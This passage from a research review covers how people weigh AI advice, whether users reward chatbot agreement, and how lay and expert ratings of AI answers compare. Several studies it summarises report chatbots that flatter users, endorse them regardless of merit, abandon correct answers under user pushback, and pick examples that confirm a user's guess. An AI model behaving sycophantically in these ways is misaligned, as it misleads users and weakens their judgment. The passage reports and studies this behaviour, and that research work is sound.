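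The average weight was 0.54, but few responses were near it. Doctors ignored the calculator in 29% of responses, adopted its number in 27%, and chose a number near the midpoint in only 12%. An average weight of about a half can therefore come from people who mostly choose between their own estimate and the calculator's.

Even if people had moved less toward distant advice, that wouldn't prove bias. Suppose a judge first estimates 100. The judge's and advisor's estimates both have a typical error (standard deviation) of 20, but one time in ten the advisor's number is junk, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000.

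| Advice | Chance that it is junk | Best weight | Best movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1% | 0.50 | 10 |
| 160 | 7% | 0.47 | 28 |
| 200 | 80% | 0.10 | 10 |

This judge reasons perfectly and still moves less toward 200 than toward 160. Chatbots do sometimes misread a question or invent a figure, so a user who distrusts a startling answer may be behaving sensibly. But if the user is prone to wild guesses, a distant answer deserves more weight, because the guess was probably wild. Whether suspicion of distant advice is a bias depends on how often the user and the chatbot are each badly wrong, which can't be judged from the distance alone. The doctors' case is clearer, because Pálfi and colleagues argue that the best weight on a validated calculator is probably close to 1. If so, the doctors were still giving it too little weight.

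### Belief change after AI advice

When an answer isn't a number, researchers can ask people how likely they think a claim is before and after they read an AI's assessment of it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person pictured was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. Their estimates were on the correct side of 50% in 61.8% of cases before they saw the prediction and 66.2% after. The AI was right 76% of the time, so they would have done better by copying it.

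People moved most when the AI contradicted a belief they had stated with near certainty. Among those who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less, the average belief rose from 2.5% to 31.8% when the AI said "over". People whose belief was just across 50% from the AI's answer moved about 8 points. People who already leaned clearly toward the AI's answer hardly moved. Among those who had put the chance of "over 21" above about 62%, hearing "over" made no detectable difference on average.

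That is odd, because agreement from a fairly accurate source should raise confidence. The AI said "over" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and about 30% of those who weren't. If its mistakes were independent of the participant's, a participant who was 70% sure that someone was over 21 should have become about 87% sure when the AI said "over". By the same calculation, a participant who put the chance at 2.5% should have raised it only to about 7%, and participants raised it much more. But they were wrong often enough that their initial certainty was probably unjustified, so a large change may have been wise.

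Kovach and colleagues found that a simple rule described the average pattern better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. Under the simple rule, people keep their belief if it already fits the recommendation, and otherwise move part of the way to the nearest belief that would fit.

Half the participants received information about the AI's accuracy beforehand, but it made little difference to how they updated. They may not have absorbed much of it. When asked afterwards how often the AI had been right, they said 68% on average, while those who had received no information said 67%.

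People who had been nearly certain that someone was under 21 moved 29 points toward the AI's answer, ending at 31.8% on average, but they still thought the person was probably under 21. In a yes-or-no test, someone with that final belief would have rejected the AI's answer, and the results would not have shown the shift.

In the experiment reported in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated factual claims and statements of opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, read an AI's reply to each statement, and rated the statement again. The AI was always correct about the factual claims, though participants didn't know this, and it supported their opinions as often as it opposed them. The paper measures two kinds of change. A belief switch is a move from one side of the question to the other, and a belief shift is the number of points a person moves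 toward or away from the AI's side.

On the factual claims, participants' agreement with the AI rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. On the opinions it rose nearly as much, from 50.0% to 65.2%, although the AI had taken a side regardless of which was right. But there was less initial disagreement on the facts, and the gain closed 46% of it, compared with 30% for the opinions. People may be easier to persuade on facts, but we can't tell whether the truth of the replies persuaded them, because they never saw a false one.

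Participants switched to the AI's side in 21% of responses. In another 38%, they stayed on the same side but became more confident when the AI agreed or less confident when it disagreed. Counting only switches would have missed these responses. Participants moved away from the AI in 19% of responses, partly because some were confused about what it had said. When Wu and colleagues scored the same responses by what participants thought the AI had said, that figure fell to 12%.

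People can also consult more than one chatbot. When Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasters saw recommendations from both AI systems, the fitted weights were 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on the city's AI and 0.28 on the personal assistant. These weights are close to equal, which would be best if all three forecasts were equally accurate and had independent errors. Real chatbots may well share errors, in which case the second opinion should get less weight than it appears to deserve.

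### When people rate advice highly but don't move

People's ratings of advice and how far they move toward it can give quite different impressions of the same advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT, some did so with another participant, and others did not discuss it. The study involved 572 people, including the human advisors.

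People rated the AI much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, and its advice much better, with each difference about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. The two advised groups may have donated similar amounts partly because the AI and human advisors, when they suggested an amount, suggested almost the same one, about £36. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, by contrast, talking to a chatbot did change people's decisions.

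People who found their advisor more agreeable also tended to think it less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both AI and human advisors. People may be less suspicious of an advisor that agrees with them, or the advisors who disagreed may have been pushier. Few people suspected manipulation, so the correlation reflects fairly small differences in suspicion.

An older experiment shows the same gap between what people think of advice and how much it sways them. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl report asking 1,269 people in May 2023 whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others. They gave some people advice in favour and others advice against, then compared the groups, without recording anyone's judgment before the advice. When ChatGPT was named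 as the source, 70% of people approved of pushing after advice in favour and 27% after advice against. Removing the argument and leaving only the recommendation made no significant difference. Among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT found it more plausible than those who thought the same words came from a moral advisor, but the named source didn't significantly change how people judged the dilemma.

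Anyone who saw only the ratings from Maier and colleagues' experiment would probably have guessed that the AI influenced people far more than the human advisors did. Movement toward advice shows whether it changed what people believe or do, which a rating of its quality does not. But a lack of movement doesn't show that people rejected the advice. In 87% of the AI conversations, ChatGPT endorsed what the person was already planning, openly or by implication. Someone who accepted that advice completely would donate exactly what they had intended to, and so would show no movement.

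## Testing whether users reward agreement

People in Maier and colleagues' charity experiment may have liked ChatGPT's advice because it mostly agreed with them, but the experiment didn't vary how much the chatbot agreed, so it can't show whether agreement was the reason. Other researchers have varied agreement, and their results give good evidence that people rate a chatbot lower when it contradicts them. The evidence that users want as much agreement as they can get is much weaker.

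### What contradiction costs a chatbot

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The first two used disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on whether they were at fault. The researchers picked four in which the forum had blamed the poster but OpenAI's GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. In one of them, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Each participant imagined being the poster, then read either a reply that approved of the poster's actions or one that gave the forum's verdict.

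In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a quarrel they had been in and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. A preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gives the chatbot's instructions. One version of the chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both had to stay polite and empathic.

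Across the three experiments, people rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher on quality than the disapproving ones. The researchers give percentages for the other measures in only two experiments, where trust was 6% to 9% higher and the stated likelihood of returning with similar questions was 13% higher. These percentages depend on where the scale starts. The 9% difference in quality in the live chats was 0.46 of a point on a scale from 1 to 7, and would have been about 11% on a scale from 0 to 6. The same figures imply that the disapproving chatbot averaged about 5 out of 7, so people who had been told for eight rounds that they had behaved unacceptably still thought the replies were fairly good.

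The choice of chatbot made a bigger difference to people's opinion of themselves. After the live chats, people who had used the approving version rated themselves 1.04 points (25%) more "in the right" than those who had used the disapproving one. In the two experiments with written disputes, the differences were 2.04 and 1.53 points. Approval also left people less willing to apologise or make amends. In one experiment, participants who were told that a person had written the reply rated the same words 0.64 points higher on quality, but the label made no significant difference to how right they felt.

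It is less clear that participants rewarded wrong answers for agreeing with them. For the written disputes, the forum's verdict can serve as a rough ground truth, and by that standard participants did prefer the wrong replies. But the researchers didn't ask participants what they thought of the dispute before they read the reply, so the study can't show how often the approving reply matched their prior belief. The real quarrels had no ground truth. The researchers looked for ones in which a reasonable person could take either side, and the disapproving chatbot condemned the user every time. Some of those users had presumably behaved well and had good reason to rate it low.

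Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, and they report that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The difference in ratings could therefore come from users rewarding approval, penalizing disapproval, or both.

Naveed and Fain tested a milder contrast, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with four sets of instructions, which they call personas. The baseline persona had no special instructions, the objective one was told to put accuracy first and point out errors, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. Two hundred people each used one persona to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become the standard. On five-point scales, participants gave the objective persona an average of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. They gave it 3.66 for treating people's views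 with respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic persona.

The objective persona was also the most accurate when a simulated user argued with it. The researchers gave each persona questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and had the simulated user argue repeatedly for a different answer. By the end, the objective persona was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic persona 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Without that pressure, the four hardly differed, each scoring 53% or 54% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

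The accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks, so they don't prove that users dislike the more accurate chatbot. The people who gave the ratings were discussing policy, not TruthfulQA questions, and there is no ground truth about whether a four-day week should be the standard. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell whether users would prefer less accurate answers. They also had 198 other people write two emails with feedback from one of the personas. They found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, so they detected no harm from a sycophantic assistant in that task.

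The objective persona may also have been rated lower for its manner. It was instructed to be direct and brief and to skip unnecessary praise. After statistical adjustment, its satisfaction score was 0.64 of a point below the baseline's, or 16% of the scale's range. In the live chats about quarrels, the disapproving chatbot trailed on quality by only 8% of the range, even though it told people they had behaved immorally, perhaps because it did so politely. The two studies asked different people different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

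Alternatively, people may not have enjoyed having their opinions unsettled. They left 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona less confident than when they started, compared with 3.6% of discussions with the baseline. Losing some confidence is often a good result of a discussion, but few people would find it satisfying.

### Feeling understood

Researchers need a chatbot that neither approves nor disapproves if they want to separate users' reward for approval from their penalty for disapproval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, built one by having GPT-4o write a reply, then removing any validating or affirming language in a second pass. They compared this neutral chatbot with a sycophantic one that agreed with users and supported their views, and gave both the same instructions on tone.

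In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot was rated higher for understanding and care (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for recognising people's strengths (by 0.73). For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was 0.07, which could easily be chance.

Another 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them, and picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the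 most objective advice.

A single rating can hide these differences. In the longest experiment, which lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 people, some participants had 12 conversations about personal matters with one of the three chatbots, and a control group had none. People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their conversations as more helpful than people who used the neutral one did. If agreement adds no information, as the smaller experiment suggests, part of what they rated as helpfulness was probably the feeling of being understood. Thumbs-up buttons are usually for rating whether a reply was helpful, so those ratings may also partly reflect that feeling.

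After three weeks, participants generally preferred to take personal problems to close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 of a point weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's users were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7. The effects on a typical user may be smaller, because the researchers chose topics in which the user was doing or considering something possibly unwise, where sycophancy should matter most.

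### More agreement than usual

Ordinary chatbots already agree with people a great deal. Cheng and colleagues compared how 11 models and human advisers (Reddit users and advice columnists) answered 3,027 requests for personal advice. They report that the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 48% more often than people did (their abstract gives 49% as an overall figure), but this is a difference in percentage points. According to the counts in the preprint, people endorsed the user in 39% of cases and the models in 77% to 94%, with an average of about 87%. The models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as people did.

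However, these rates exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed the user nor objected, which were most of the replies from both people and models. People clearly endorsed the user in 12% of all their replies, and the models did so in 11% to 40% of theirs, so most models still endorsed users more often than people did.

Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between their baseline persona and either of the sycophantic ones, which agreed with users even more. But with only about 50 people per persona, they could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point.

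Conlon and Schwardmann could detect much smaller differences, because the participants in their experiment on economic decisions had about 10,000 conversations. Of the considerations raised by the more sycophantic of their two chatbots, 77% supported the user's side, compared with 62% for the ordinary one. After each conversation, people rated how useful and enjoyable it was from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. One participant in a hundred had one of these choices carried out, which gave everyone some reason to choose carefully.

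People rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 of a point less useful and 0.03 of a point less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, and the last could well be due to chance. Still, they make a strong preference for extra agreement unlikely. The questions could detect other preferences, since people rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 of a point more useful than the older GPT-4o and were over 5 percentage points more likely to want it again.

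Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have set their models to about the level of agreement that users like best. When they sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but the models released since 2024 show no trend towards more sycophancy. The experiment can show that more agreement doesn't help, but it can't show that users like the present level best, because it didn't include a chatbot less agreeable than usual.

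### What agreement does to decisions

Whether a chatbot pleases people does not show whether it misleads them, so its effect on their decisions needs separate evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, which few experts expected. They described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. Only 10.0% predicted that it would bring people together by as much as it did. Conlon and Schwardmann had drawn the experts' attention to sycophancy just before asking for their predictions, which probably made the predictions more pessimistic.

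Conlon and Schwardmann explain the result by saying that even slanted advice carries information, and that people who expect the slant can allow for it. Suppose people are evenly split on a yes-or-no question, so half must be wrong, and everyone is 70% sure of their own side. One side puts the chance of yes at 70% and the other at 30%, so they are 40 points apart. Suppose also that a sycophantic chatbot supports 90% of the users who are right and 60% of those who are wrong.

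Someone who knows these rates learns little when the chatbot agrees with them, so their confidence rises only from 70% to 78%. They learn more when it disagrees, because it rarely does, and their confidence falls to 37%. On average, confidence falls to about 68%, even though the chatbot agrees with three users out of four. The next table shows what happens when users misjudge the chatbot.

| Chatbot supports users who are right / wrong | Users assume | Distance between the sides afterwards |
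|---|---|---|
| 90% / 60% | 90% / 60% | 35 points |
| 90% / 75% | 90% / 60% | 41 points |
| 90% / 60% | 75% / 25% | 53 points |

In the second row, the chatbot is more sycophantic than users expect, and the two sides' views end up about where they began. This is roughly what happened with the more sycophantic chatbot in the experiment. In the last row, users believe the chatbot is impartial, and it moves the two sides' views far apart.

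Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer, such as working out a tax bill. People's choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts, and among people who used AI at least weekly, who had presumably had more chance to learn its habits. The last two findings are correlations, though. A chatbot's statements depend partly on what the user says, and frequent users may differ from other people in many ways.

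People may also fail to notice the slant. According to the preprint, participants in the live chats about quarrels described the approving chatbot as objective or unbiased in 7% of their comments about it, compared with 8% for the disapproving one. This is weak evidence, because few people mentioned objectivity at all.

A slant is especially hard to allow for when it lies in the choice of examples. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports an experiment adapted from a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. They told a chatbot their guess, and it gave them another set of numbers. Someone who guesses "going up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel surer of the guess, but 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the true rule, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

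Of the people who used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 without special instructions about which numbers to show, only 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sets of even numbers. The default chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one with sycophantic instructions. Flattery doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because people found the rule more often when the chatbot had instructions to praise their thinking (11.8%) than when it had to pick numbers confirming their guess (8.4%).

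The same paper gives a mathematical argument that this can happen to a rational person. Suppose someone considers several possible rules, picks one according to its probability, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot then generates examples from that rule instead of the real one. If the person treats the examples as independent evidence, their confidence in the chosen rule will tend to grow with each example. But the examples depend only on the guess, so the probability that people assign to the true rule does not change on average. The error comes entirely from mistaking where the examples came from, not from vanity or a wish to be right.

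Results are similar for politics. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* summarises a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues, in which short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and certain. People also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. But Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models did not change attitudes in that study, and that versions explicitly instructed to be sycophantic or the opposite did so only sometimes.

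### Whether the findings conflict

These experiments seem to disagree about whether people like sycophancy, but they compared quite different pairs of chatbots.

| Study | More agreeable chatbot | Less agreeable chatbot | Users preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approves of the user | Disapproves of the user | The approving one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirms the user's views | Neutral | The affirming one |
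| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary | Puts accuracy first | The ordinary one |
| Naveed and Fain | Strongly sycophantic | Ordinary | Neither, detectably |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic than usual | Ordinary | The ordinary one, slightly |

In the first row, Cheng and colleagues compared roughly the usual amount of approval with far less than usual, since they found that their approving chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models did. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount with more. Both results can be true, because ratings seem to rise as a chatbot goes from disapproving to ordinary and then level off.

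The second row fits this pattern if the affirming chatbot was about as agreeable as an ordinary one. Ibrahim and colleagues made their neutral chatbot by removing the affirmation from ordinary replies, so it was less agreeable than usual. But they didn't ask anyone to choose between the affirming chatbot and an ordinary one, so people may still want more agreement than ordinary chatbots give them in conversations about personal problems.

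Baselines also explain much of the apparent conflict over people's judgment. Everyone in the quarrel experiments got a reply, so the results can't show whether approval made people surer that they were right or disapproval made them less sure. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that after a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral one. They were also no less able to take that person's perspective. Disapproval may therefore have produced a good part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found. However, Cheng and colleagues asked how right the user had been, which isn't quite the same as asking how much the other person was to blame.

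The results from the number puzzle and the economic decisions can be reconciled, because a biased advisor can be worse than impartial evidence but better than no advice. In the puzzle, an ordinary chatbot did much worse than random examples, which are impartial. In the economic decisions, it did better than no advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in convergence between moral and other tasks, or between tasks with and without a right answer. However, their moral tasks included sharing a few dollars with a stranger, which is much less personal than a family quarrel. The subject of the conversation could still matter, since hearing that you treated your sister badly probably hurts more than hearing that you should invest less in shares. They accept that agreement may do more harm where people's identity is at stake.

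How researchers measure preference also matters. Participants in the quarrel experiments each used one chatbot and said how likely they would be to return, an answer that had no consequences. The 500 people who tried three chatbots could compare them, but their choice had no consequences either. Only Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made choices that might count, and they showed no preference for extra sycophancy. Their unpaid ratings of usefulness and enjoyment showed the same pattern, so the result shouldn't be attributed to the incentive. The preference for ordinary approval over a cooler response hasn't had a comparable test with consequences.

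There is good evidence that people rate a chatbot lower when it contradicts them. They do so in quarrels and in policy discussions, and whether the chatbot is polite or blunt, though bluntness may account for some of the effect. A company that makes its chatbot challenge users more often should expect some loss of approval, even if the users are better off. Making a chatbot more flattering does not always win more approval in policy discussions or economic decisions, and the effect is untested for personal advice. Developers guided only by ratings would have a reason to keep chatbots about as agreeable as they are now, but no clear reason to make them more agreeable.

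None of these experiments tested the case that matters most for judging facts, where the chatbot correctly contradicts a user's mistaken belief. Testing it would take a crossed design with factual questions. Users might penalize disagreement less in that case, because someone told that antibiotics won't cure a cold has less to resent than someone told that they behaved immorally, and can check the claim with a pharmacist.

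## Comparing lay ratings with expert ratings

To test whether people accept correct answers, researchers need an answer key, but much of what people ask chatbots, such as what to do about a baby's cough, doesn't have one. Researchers therefore often have experts and lay people rate the same answers, and treat the experts' ratings as the nearest thing to ground truth. Lay ratings mostly compare poorly with expert ratings, but the gap is much wider for some qualities than for others, and expert ratings are a less reliable standard than they seem.

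### How to compare two panels

Lay and expert panels should be asked the same question about the same answers, without knowing who or what wrote them. If doctors rate whether an answer is accurate and patients rate whether they trust it, any difference between the panels may come from the questions they were asked. Each quality also needs its own rating, because a single overall score can't show whether lay people missed an error or noticed it and cared more about clarity.

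Before comparing the panels, researchers should check how well the members of each panel agree with one another. They usually report one of two statistics. A correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, even if one set is higher overall. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

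Correlation and alpha can give opposite impressions of how well lay and expert ratings agree. Suppose experts score four answers 5, 5, 5 and 4, and lay people score them 4, 4, 4 and 3. The correlation is 1 because both panels put the same answer last. Alpha (calculated from squared differences) is 0 because the lay scores are always a point lower and the experts' scores hardly vary. Correlation matters more for ranking answers, and alpha matters more for deciding whether an answer passes a fixed standard.

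Agreement within a panel limits how well it can agree with anyone else. The reliability of a panel's average rating is the correlation to expect between it and the average of a second panel recruited in the same way. Random disagreement then puts a ceiling on the correlation between lay people and experts:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of lay average × reliability of expert average)

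If the lay panel's average rating has a reliability of 0.3 and the expert panel's has 0.8, the highest correlation we can expect between them is 0.49. An observed correlation of 0.4 would mean that the panels were judging nearly the same thing, and recruiting more lay raters would raise the correlation. If both averages are reliable and still don't correlate, more raters won't help, because the lay panel is consistently judging something different from the experts.

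### Doctors and lay people on medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer 150 questions that people had asked doctors on the website HealthTap. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. From these ratings, the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. About 300 lay people then took part in three experiments, which used 30 high-accuracy answers, 30 low-accuracy answers and 30 of the doctors' replies. In the most useful experiment, 96 people each judged ten answers without being told the source.

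| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The low-accuracy answers did about as well as the doctors' on every measure. If we take the physicians' verdicts as ground truth, participants accepted 95% of the better answers and 87% of the worse ones, a difference of only 8 percentage points. MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, which summarizes the study under its later title, warns of a "high tendency to follow the potentially harmful medical advice".

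Three expert verdicts of "maybe" and one "yes" were enough to put an answer in the low-accuracy group, so some of those answers may have contained nothing false. The lay people answered a slightly different question, because they could choose only "valid" or "not valid". Many of them might have chosen "maybe" if they had been given the option.

The comparison with doctors is also less alarming than it sounds. The doctors' forum replies were brief, some were careless, and one repeated the patient's question before answering it. Participants found these replies harder to understand than the AI's. Six other physicians, who rated the answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI and the doctors. The small gap between the two groups of AI answers is better evidence that lay people struggle to spot medical errors.

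Shekar and colleagues expect the same of newer models because these also state falsehoods fluently. But newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3 did, and the experiment can't show whether people would notice the remaining ones.

### Choosing among a chatbot's suggestions

Chatbots often list several possibilities and leave the user to choose. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in Britain and recorded what chatbots suggested and what people kept. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, terrible headache, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario, and their combined lists became the answer key. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, consulted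 GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and named the conditions they considered relevant. A control group instead used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search.

The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Participants' own judgment therefore added less than five percentage points over choosing at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

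This is nearly a direct measure of how well lay people select, because the right and wrong candidates appeared in the same conversation, in the same chatbot's prose, and participants had to choose some of them. It is not fully direct because participants could add their own ideas. If everything on their lists had come from the chatbot, they would have kept about 68% of its correct suggestions and 56% of its incorrect ones, a discrimination of roughly 13 points. Even this may overstate their ability, since by another of the paper's counts a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but in fewer than 34.5% of final answers.

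Bean and colleagues did not ask what participants suspected before the chat, so participants may have made some of their choices because the chatbot agreed with their suspicions. Several people mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which suggests they already had an answer in mind.

In some conversations, the model never suggested a relevant condition for the participant to select. When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, far more often than they did when talking to participants. The gap arose partly because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Two participants described the headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light in similar words, but only one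 mentioned that the pain had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models also made mistakes of their own, for example by giving too much weight to a minor detail in the message.

Something similar happens in law. In *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight other undergraduates read about real civil cases for two minutes each, then described them from memory as if asking for legal advice. The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered essential. The other students included 68.1%, although their messages were almost as long. The percentages are rough because there were so few participants, but lay people plausibly don't know which facts matter.

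In people's own conversations, a chatbot's reply can be sensible given what they typed but wrong given what they left out. A panel study that gives everyone a fixed question and answer misses this problem, so it may overestimate how well people would judge the replies they get themselves. People may also never check those replies. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied Reddit users who had taken legal advice from AI. A minority compared several models or asked other users before acting, while some acted on the advice because it sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them.

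Overall, the control group in the medical experiment had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, so people did worse at this with the chatbots than with their usual methods. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. The models date from 2024, and a chatbot that made fewer wrong suggestions would improve users' answers without making users any better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

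### Two panels on the same summaries

Lay people may misjudge medical answers simply because they lack medical knowledge. News summaries are a useful comparison because anyone who reads the article can check whether a summary is faithful to it. SummEval, a public dataset used to test automatic evaluation, contains 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 computer systems from the same 100 articles. Three experts in summarisation and five crowdworkers, given the same instructions, rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

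The collection's creators found almost no correlation between the two panels' ratings. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) examines what this means for an automatic judge, a language model that rates answers in place of people. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A developer who checked the judge against the experts would conclude that it worked fairly well, but would reject it after checking it against the crowdworkers. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did.

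Random disagreement among the crowdworkers doesn't explain the low correlation between their ratings and the experts'. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. For coherence, the average rating had a reliability of 0.83 for the crowdworkers and 0.79 for the experts, which would allow a correlation of up to 0.81 between the two averages, but the actual correlation was 0.04.

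Narayanan then looked at what the ratings depended on. The system that wrote the summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, which is no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings were therefore useless for choosing the best of the 16 systems, even though they were reliable. The source article accounted for more of the variation in their ratings, 11% to 16%, but with 100 articles chance alone would account for about 6%, so the article explains only a small part of the crowdworkers' agreement. Most of what they agreed on remains unidentified, but length can be ruled out because it hardly correlated with their ratings.

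Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, found that the crowdworkers barely distinguished the four qualities, even though they were asked about each one separately. Across all pairs of qualities, the alpha between the two sets of scores averaged 0.45 for the crowdworkers and 0.05 for the experts.

Between the panels, alpha was 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance, −0.35 for consistency and −0.39 for fluency. The negative values probably arose because the panels scored at different levels, as in the example of the four answers. For fluency, the experts gave 86% of the summaries full marks, whereas the crowdworkers' most common score was 4. Narayanan's correlations for consistency and fluency are 0.01 and 0.05, so the crowdworkers' rankings were unrelated to the experts' rather than the reverse of them.

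None of this proves that the experts were right. When they first rated the summaries, they agreed with one another slightly less (alpha 0.41) than the crowdworkers did (0.49), who rated once and alone. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 in a second round because they could see one another's scores. Narayanan concludes only that the panels aren't interchangeable.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had earlier planted the errors themselves, so they knew which answers were wrong. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, some correct and some with deliberate mistakes, and edited the results by hand. One answer with major errors recommended dealing with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. People then compared the answers in pairs, and Wu and Aji turned the votes into Elo ratings,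 a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will beat the other.

When crowdworkers judged accuracy alone, their votes produced a rating of 963 for short correct answers and 955 for short answers with several major errors. Based on those ratings, the correct answer would be expected to win 51% of the time. Experts' votes produced ratings of 1040 and 787, for an expected win rate of 81%. Crowdworkers did a little better with longer answers. In a general comparison of quality, their ratings imply that a correct answer would beat one with major errors 59% of the time, compared with 83% for experts.

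Readers don't need special knowledge to be suspicious of Floga, so many of the crowdworkers were probably skimming. The experts' only stated qualification was a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so the gap between the two groups' ratings may reflect care more than expertise. The experts also judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs, so their ratings are imprecise. Someone asking about their own health has more reason to read closely than a crowdworker paid by the task, so these results may understate how well ordinary users judge answers.

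### Gaps that depend on the question

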